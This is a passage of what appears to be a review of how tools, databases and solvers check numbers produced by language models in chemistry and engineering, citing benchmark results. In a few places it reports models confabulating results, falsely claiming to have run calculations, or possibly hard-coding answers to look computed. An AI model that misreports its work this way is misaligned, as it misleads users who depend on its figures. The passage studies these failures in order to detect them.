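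Polat and colleagues tested this with 52 tasks in which models had to calculate a molar mass, choose the heavier of two compounds, or choose the more stable of two crystal forms. Accuracy was 83% without checking and 80% when the program checked only formulas and formation energies, a difference that could be due to chance.

Their breakdown shows that checking brought no gain because it made more answers wrong than it fixed. Wrong formulas or energies had made 9% of the final answers wrong, and checking fixed 28% of those, a gain of about 2.5 percentage points. It also made 8% of the right answers wrong, a loss of about 6.6 points. Of 205 flags that the researchers examined, 203 concerned side remarks that did not affect the answer.

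They then had the program calculate the final quantity from the verified formula or energy and send the result to the model whenever the model's answer differed. Accuracy rose to 90%, and on molar masses alone it rose from 86% to 95%. Some improvement was to be expected, because this extra check does the calculation for the model.

Nearly all of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which went from 73% to 100%. GPT-5.5 went from 71% to 73%. The researchers say the two frontier models didn't improve because they had no room to, which doesn't fit GPT-5.5's starting score of 71%. Replies were limited to 1,400 tokens and missing answers counted as wrong, so GPT-5.5 may have run out of space before answering. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

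### Checks against properties computed from the structure

Some properties can be calculated directly from a molecule's structure, so a checker doesn't need a database entry for the molecule. *Trustworthy Molecular AI* (Cook and Masala, 2026) used RDKit, a free chemistry program, to check descriptions of 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. The software reads each structure from its SMILES string and searches the description for claims about rings, chemical groups and properties. It then calculates the real features, labels each claim as verified or hallucinated, and records features that the description leaves out.

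They tested three fairly small models and searched 37,884 outputs from each for a value of logP, the measure of lipophilicity. TxGemma, a model for drug research, gave a value in 94% of its outputs, with an average error of 2.56, which is a factor of more than 300 because the scale is logarithmic. Llama 3.1 8B gave a value in 58%, with an average error of 2.68. MolT5, which translates between molecules and text, gave only 36 values.

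RDKit estimates logP by adding up contributions from the atoms, so a model could recall a measured value and still not match RDKit's. Molecular weights and ring counts don't have this problem, but a harmless difference in format can still look like an error. Bartmann and colleagues therefore put answers into a standard form before grading them.

Finding the claims in the text is again a weak point, and Cook and Masala acknowledge that mistakes at this stage carry over into the verdicts. To allow for spelling variants, their software also accepts names of chemical groups that differ by up to three letters. This could let real errors through, since "amine" and "amide" are different groups but differ by only one letter.

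### Values without a matching entry

Many quantities have no usable database entry. Polat and colleagues tried looking up compounds by name, as an ordinary assistant would have to, instead of using the prepared links from their main test. They found all 141 molecules in PubChem but formation energies for only 23 of 101 entries. For rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, the search returned the crystal structure of a different form.

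CCCBDB covers 2,186 atoms and small molecules, most of them with fewer than 30 atoms. Ampicillin, with 43 atoms, is larger than most entries. Water is small enough to look up, and its entry would expose the invented answer of −76.0412 hartree from the earlier example. But databases usually give a molecule's energy in its relaxed shape, so the listed value would not quite match the energy at the chemist's bond lengths.

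If the exact compound is missing from a database, data on similar ones can still help. In *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026), access to earlier cases cut a model's average error on formation energies by 51 to 63%, depending on the method. A specialised prediction program's average error was about one twentieth of the unaided model's. *PhyVer*, by Chen, Zhan and colleagues, instead translates claims about materials into physical calculations at several levels of accuracy.

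A number can be correct even if a program finds no match for it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked the numbers in papers written by AI research agents against the agents' own result files. The program confirmed 85 numbers, and human reviewers agreed with 78 of them. But it confirmed only 23% of all the numbers, and the reviewers found a proper source for most of the rest.

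Finding the same digits in a file doesn't prove much either. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the value accepted 87 to 95% of these. An agent that had calculated the energy of water with both STO-3G and cc-pVDZ could make the same mistake by reporting the STO-3G energy, about −74.96 hartree, as the cc-pVDZ result.

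To avoid this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues also compare the words around a number with the label of the matching result. A language model given the same evidence found sources for more of the numbers but accepted about three times as many from the wrong source.

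## Having code or a solver produce the number

A model that can't carry out a long calculation in text can often write a program that does. Running the program produces the number and avoids most arithmetic errors, but the model still chooses the equation, the inputs and the method.

### Dividing the work

Suppose an engineer asks for the position of a satellite in a stretched orbit with an eccentricity *e* of 0.6. The "mean anomaly" *M*, an angle that grows steadily with time, is 0.6 radians. The position depends on a different angle, the eccentric anomaly *E*, and Kepler's equation connects the two:

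M = E − e sin E

No simple formula gives *E*, so the usual method is to guess a value and correct it repeatedly. With a tool, the work goes like this:

1. The model reads the question, recognises that it needs Kepler's equation and picks out the two inputs.
2. It writes a program that searches for the *E* at which E − 0.6 sin E − 0.6 equals zero, starting from a guess of 0.6.
3. A computer runs the program. The Newton–Raphson method, which uses the slope of the curve at each guess to find the next one, gives 1.2711, 1.1522, 1.1469 and 1.1469 again.
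4. The model, or the software around it, copies 1.147 into the answer.

A model working without a tool might substitute only once, taking *E* as 0.6 + 0.6 sin 0.6. That gives 0.939, which is 18% too low.

The approach goes back to two methods published by 2023, program-aided language models (PAL) and Program of Thoughts prompting. In both, the model writes its reasoning as a program, and an interpreter does the arithmetic.

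### A solver for engineering equations

Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, tested this division of labour on 100 problems, including Kepler's equation, from seven fields. They used six models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For direct answers, they prompted the model to return only a number. For solver-assisted answers, the model wrote the equation and a starting guess, and a Newton–Raphson program computed the solution.

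Each model's error is the relative error of its answers, averaged over the problems. For direct answers, it ranged from 0.765 to 1.237 across models, so a typical model's error was about as large as the correct value. With the solver, it fell to between 0.225 and 0.301, a reduction of 67.9% to 81.8% depending on the model.

The gain varied greatly between fields:

| Field | Problems | Error, direct | Error, with solver | Reduction |
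|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 16 | 5.098 | 0.353 | 93.1% |
| Structural engineering | 13 | 0.223 | 0.128 | 42.5% |
| Heat transfer | 11 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 38.8% |
| Chemical engineering | 12 | 0.457 | 0.387 | 15.3% |
| Orbital mechanics | 16 | 0.301 | 0.273 | 9.2% |
| Fluid mechanics | 16 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 7.2% |
| Thermodynamics | 16 | 0.389 | 0.390 | −0.2% |

The 16 electronics problems account for more than three quarters of the total direct error. Without them, the solver reduces the average error by only about 16%.

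The electronics result is also hard to explain. The task is to find the voltage across a diode in a simple circuit, and for the range of circuits described, the correct answer is always between about 0.46 and 0.84 volts. Always answering 0.7 volts, the usual rule of thumb, would never be more than about 51% off, yet the average error was 510%. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the error to the exponential in the diode equation, which makes the current extremely sensitive to the voltage. But the task is to find the voltage, which barely changes with the current. Answers of around 4 volts would give an average error of that size, so perhaps some models gave a different quantity or some reference answers are wrong.

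The reference answers are also rounded to three decimal places, which can make correct answers look wrong. In one problem, the friction factor of a water pipe is 0.0195. The rounded reference would be 0.019, so a correct direct answer would count as 2.6% wrong. The effect is much larger for thermodynamics answers of around a thousandth, where a true value of 0.0014 becomes 0.001. The solver had an advantage because its answers were rounded the same way as the reference. It also stopped when it came within 0.0001 of the reference answer, and a real user would not have that answer.

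Even so, the solver did not improve results in thermodynamics. These problems use the van der Waals equation to find the volume of a gas, and Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the failures to wrongly written equations and poor starting guesses. A poor guess alone can lead to a wrong answer. For carbon dioxide at 270 kelvin and 40 bar, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.077, 0.126 and 0.401 litres per mole. The smallest is the volume of a liquid and the largest that of a gas. A solver that starts near the liquid volume will return 0.077 without warning, even if the question was about the gas.

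In fluid mechanics, the direct answers were already fairly good. The researchers think the models had learned the approximate formulas and charts that engineers use for pipe friction.

### Code against direct answers in atmospheric science

Ran and colleagues, who looked for models falsely claiming to have run a calculation, found a much smaller benefit from code. Their benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench, has 436 problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and air pollution. Many problems ask for several quantities, and an answer passes only if all of them are within 5% of the reference values.

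In code mode, the model writes a Python function, an interpreter runs it, and the grader checks only the values the function returns. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in all, but it can't retry if the code runs and returns a wrong number. In direct mode, the model works in text and states its answer.

| Model | Code | Direct |
|---|---|---|
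| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with reasoning | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 79.4% | 80.3% |

Scores for direct answers and for code never differed by more than three percentage points, and direct answers did slightly better in two of the six cases. Switching on reasoning helped more than running code, raising GPT-5.5's score in code mode by 6.8 points.

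Part of code's small advantage came from length limits. GPT-5.5 with reasoning ran out of space before answering in seven of its direct-mode runs, which explains about a quarter of the two-point gap between its direct and code modes. In code mode, even the longest problem, with 11 parts, needed fewer than 40 lines of Python.

Having to write a program can also make a weak model less accurate. When the small Qwen 3.5 9B had to return only code, its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 52.7%. Many of its functions could not run because they lacked default values for their inputs, although the physics was often right.

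The high scores probably don't come from memorised answers. Ran and colleagues changed the numbers in 346 of the problems and recalculated the correct answers, and no model's accuracy changed significantly. But GPT-5.5 helped select and verify the problems. When a textbook gave no answer, a problem entered the benchmark only if GPT-5.5 and two other models agreed on one, so GPT-5.5's score may be somewhat inflated.

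### Why the two studies differ

The engineering study measured average error, which a few very large errors can dominate. Suppose a model gets 99 out of 100 problems exactly right and gives 100 times the correct value on the other. Its mean relative error is 0.99, close to the averages for direct answers in the engineering study, but it would score 99% on a pass-or-fail test with a 5% tolerance.

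The two studies also differed in their prompts, models and problems. Kodathala and Vunnam asked for only a number and used the chat versions of the GPT models. Ran and colleagues let models write out their working even in direct mode, and their strongest model was newer. Nearly all the engineering problems required iteration, whereas many of the atmospheric ones needed only a formula or two.

In the tests mentioned earlier, how much a tool helped also depended on the problems. A Python interpreter helped Claude Opus 4.6 much more on olympiad-level problems than a calculator helped GPT-5.2 on hypersonic flow. A tool helps most when the calculation is long and the model can already set it up, and computing a Hartree–Fock energy is an extreme case of this.

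### What code adds to an iteration

One of the atmospheric problems concerns electrically charged particles in air. It asks how large a particle with two, three or four charges must be to drift through an electric field as fast as a singly charged particle 100 nanometres across. The condition is

n C(D) / D = C(D₀) / D₀

where *n* is the number of charges, *D* is the unknown diameter and *D₀* is 100 nanometres. The factor *C* corrects for the way tiny particles slip between air molecules. It depends on the diameter, so *D* appears on the left in two places and the model has to iterate.

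A program solved the equation by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer, and found the correct diameters of 151.6, 196.4 and 238.1 nanometres. In one set of direct answers, GPT-5.5 without reasoning did not iterate and gave 178.7, 254.1 and 328.1. Qwen 3.6 27B with reasoning mentioned iterating but did not do it, and gave 160, 216 and 270. If a model presents such numbers as the solution of the equation, they are confabulated, even though the formula above them is correct.

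This example makes the difference look larger than it was. Over 18 runs in each mode, the models solved the problem 12 times directly and 13 times with code. In other runs, they did carry out a few rounds of iteration in text. Even in the set above, GPT-5.5 with reasoning got the right diameters without code.

Code made a bigger difference in a problem about water vapour flowing towards a cloud droplet. The correct flux is negative, because vapour flows from moist air to drier air. Models usually wrote the law with its minus sign, but in direct mode they kept the sign in only 6 of 18 answers. They often switched to reporting "the magnitude" at the last step. In code mode, they kept the sign in 14 of 18. A program computes the formula as written, so it keeps the minus sign unless the model drops it from the code, as Qwen 3.6 27B did.

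These problems are not typical, because Ran and colleagues chose them to show how the modes differ. They conclude that code helps only models that already have the right method, since a model with the wrong method often writes that method into the program.

### Multiple choice overstates calculating ability

A model can pick the right multiple-choice option without being able to calculate the answer. Ran and colleagues measured this with AtmosSci-Bench, an older collection of 67 problem templates with ten sets of numbers each. They asked each question twice, first with four options and then with the options hidden, so that the model had to write a program.

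Guessing alone gives 25% on a four-option test. The standard correction for a score *p* is

(p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

which turns 25% into zero and leaves 100% unchanged. The researchers also found that 19 templates had faulty answer keys or were otherwise defective. The table leaves these out and uses a generous tolerance of 20% for the calculated answers.

| Model | Right option | Corrected for guessing | Right value calculated |
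|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 96.5% | 95.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 81.1% | 69.0% |

The remaining gap is 12 to 27 points. With the faulty templates included, it is 20 to 39 points for the six models compared.

The models' replies show that answer options can rescue a wrong calculation. A model often calculated the same wrong value as in code mode, then chose the nearest option, sometimes after noting that its own value was not on the list. Some questions also ask for several quantities but take only one letter as the answer, so a model can get credit without calculating them all correctly. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model can produce the right number without answer options.

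### A result only partly due to software

*Augmented and Programmatically Optimized LLM Prompts Reduce Chemical Hallucinations* (Reed, 2025) reports a widely quoted improvement in predicting a molecule's topological polar surface area, a rough measure of how much of its surface belongs to atoms such as oxygen and nitrogen. Drug researchers use it to judge whether a compound is likely to pass through the gut wall. The standard method sums a fixed contribution from each polar group. Acetic acid, for example, has a doubly bonded oxygen (17.07) and a hydroxyl group (20.23), which gives 37.30 square ångströms.

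When asked directly about 140 molecules, GPT-4o-mini had a root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, of 62.34 square ångströms. With Reed's method, this fell to 11.76. (An earlier preprint gives 59.41 and 7.44.) The median error fell from 49.43 to 0.02, so most of the remaining error came from a minority of molecules, often ones with more nitrogen atoms.

The number came only partly from a program. Software found the polar groups in each molecule, looked up their contributions and put both in the prompt. The model then wrote its own list of contributions, and a program added them up. An automatic procedure had also chosen the instructions and worked examples in the prompt.

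Most of the improvement seems to have come from the worked examples. Removing them raised the error to 42.72, while removing the list of groups and the table of contributions raised it only to 16.99. The experiment is therefore better evidence for good prompting than for handing a calculation to a tool. The model had little need to write the numbers for this property, since RDKit, the chemistry program Reed used to find the groups, can calculate the whole surface area itself.

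### Errors that survive a successful run

A program can run without an error and still give the wrong answer. *MolViBench* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on writing programs for 358 chemistry tasks, which ranged from calculating a molecular weight to screening a library of possible drugs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but while 98.9% of its programs ran, only 39.7% passed. The pass rate was 78.7% on the simplest tasks and 7.8% on the hardest.

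These figures overstate the chemical mistakes, because many programs failed on output format. In a looser test, which also accepted any program that used all the same kinds of RDKit function as the reference solution, 62.8% passed. However, a program that uses the right functions can still give the wrong result.

Error messages helped models fix crashes more than they helped them fix mistakes in the chemistry. When Claude Opus 4.6 could revise its code after seeing error messages, the share of programs that ran rose from 94.1% to 98.9%, but the pass rate rose only from 38.8% to 39.7%. Having a second copy of the model test the programs lowered the pass rate to 34.1%.

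The atmospheric benchmark gives clearer examples of what goes wrong. One problem requires a formula for how far a plume of smoke spreads sideways after travelling a distance *x* in metres. The formula that several models used, which was not the one the problem specified, is

0.08 x (1 + 0.0001 x)^(−1/2)

Qwen 3.5 397B gave the correct coefficient, 0.08, but replaced the rest of the formula with x^0.90. At one kilometre, its version gives 40 metres instead of 76. Running the code would not catch this error, because the interpreter evaluates either formula correctly.

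In the same problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the wrong physical regime. It treated the air as stable because it was night, but the sky was completely overcast, which makes the air neutral. Ran and colleagues wrote 67 problems to test for such mistakes by changing one condition so that the usual method no longer applied. Counting only problems whose original version it could solve, the best configuration failed 3% of the changed versions and the worst failed 36%. The models did worst when the change took a standard approximation outside its valid range, solving 42% of those problems. In the clearest case, seven of nine configurations gave exactly the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

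Running several models and comparing their programs may not reveal such an error. On one hard gravity problem, 27 of 48 runs returned the same wrong value.

A code interpreter does not supply a missing formula. When Ran and colleagues removed formulas and constants from the text of 169 problems, the strongest of four models lost 1.8 points in code mode, but one with 9 billion parameters lost 18.5.

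A solver also doesn't detect mistakes with units. If the program for Kepler's equation used a sine function that expects degrees, it would converge smoothly to 0.606 instead of 1.147. Models made similar mistakes on the atmospheric problems, in long formulas with mixed units, and some confused a particle's radius with its diameter.

The model also has to choose the right tool and use it. Van Weesep, Genheden and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Modularity of Agentic Systems for Drug Discovery*, gave older models 17 chemistry tools and 26 questions. The models did not always use a tool to count the rotatable bonds in ethene, which is simple enough that they could recall or guess the answer, zero. On average, agents that wrote code scored 2.5 to 12.9 points higher out of 100 than agents that called tools one at a time, but they scored lower on some questions, including one about the molecular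 weight of caffeine. This is only mild support for letting agents write code, because there were so few questions and another language model judged the answers.

Some tools are inaccurate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the prediction errors of chemistry tools limit the agents that use them. An agent may report such a tool's output faithfully and still be wrong, though it would not have confabulated the number.

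None of these tests asked an agent for a Hartree–Fock or DFT energy, so their success rates may not apply to the chemist's water calculation. Quantum-chemistry programs leave more choices to the user, including the level of theory, the charge and the geometry, and a program can run without crashing even when any one of these is wrong.

### What a tool arrangement needs

Suppose the chemist connects a model to Psi4 and wants to be sure that the energy in the reply came from it.

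Psi4 must finish before the model writes its answer. This has good experimental support. In Gurram's experiment, many invented results arose because the software let the model keep writing after it requested a tool. Structured requests also made one model call its tools much more often.

**The reported number must come from the program's output.** It is safest to have software copy it, as the grader in AtmosCoder-Bench does. ClimateGPT-70B wrote a correct program that returned 0.000005, but its text gave the result as 1,500,000. The answer passed because the grader ignored the text. Qwen 3.6 27B listed outputs supposedly from its code, but they differed from the real ones from the seventh digit on. These cases show that the rule can matter, though no experiment here measured how many errors it prevents in ordinary use.

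The program must also calculate the number, because a model could write a one-line program that just prints −76.026633, and the number would still come from a real run. Ran and colleagues guarded against this in their reference solutions by searching the code for hard-coded answers and changing the inputs to see whether the output changed. The chemist can do the second check by stretching the bonds and running the program again.

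**A failed run must be reported as a failure.** The experiment by Sethi and colleagues supports this, since no model gave a dishonest reply when the tool itself reported an error. A program that catches all its own errors can hide a failure from the model. *MolViBench* instructed models to catch errors and return an empty value for invalid input, so a program could count as having run even if its calculation had failed. Software that computes a Hartree–Fock energy should check that the self-consistent loop converged before returning the number.

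Keeping the inputs, the code and the full output is good practice, but not a tested way to reduce errors. In the review *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (2025, updated to September 2026), Kumar, Kumar and Lagun argue that a result should be attributed to the whole system of model and tools unless tests can separate their contributions. They therefore call for researchers to record where results came from and to keep the system's state reproducible.

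Such records make some mistakes easy to find. If the model entered the bond length of 0.96 in bohr, the atomic unit of length, instead of ångströms, Psi4 would treat the molecule as far too small and calculate a repulsion between the nuclei of about 17.3 hartree instead of 9.17. The chemist would find that figure in the saved output but not in a reply that gave only the final energy.
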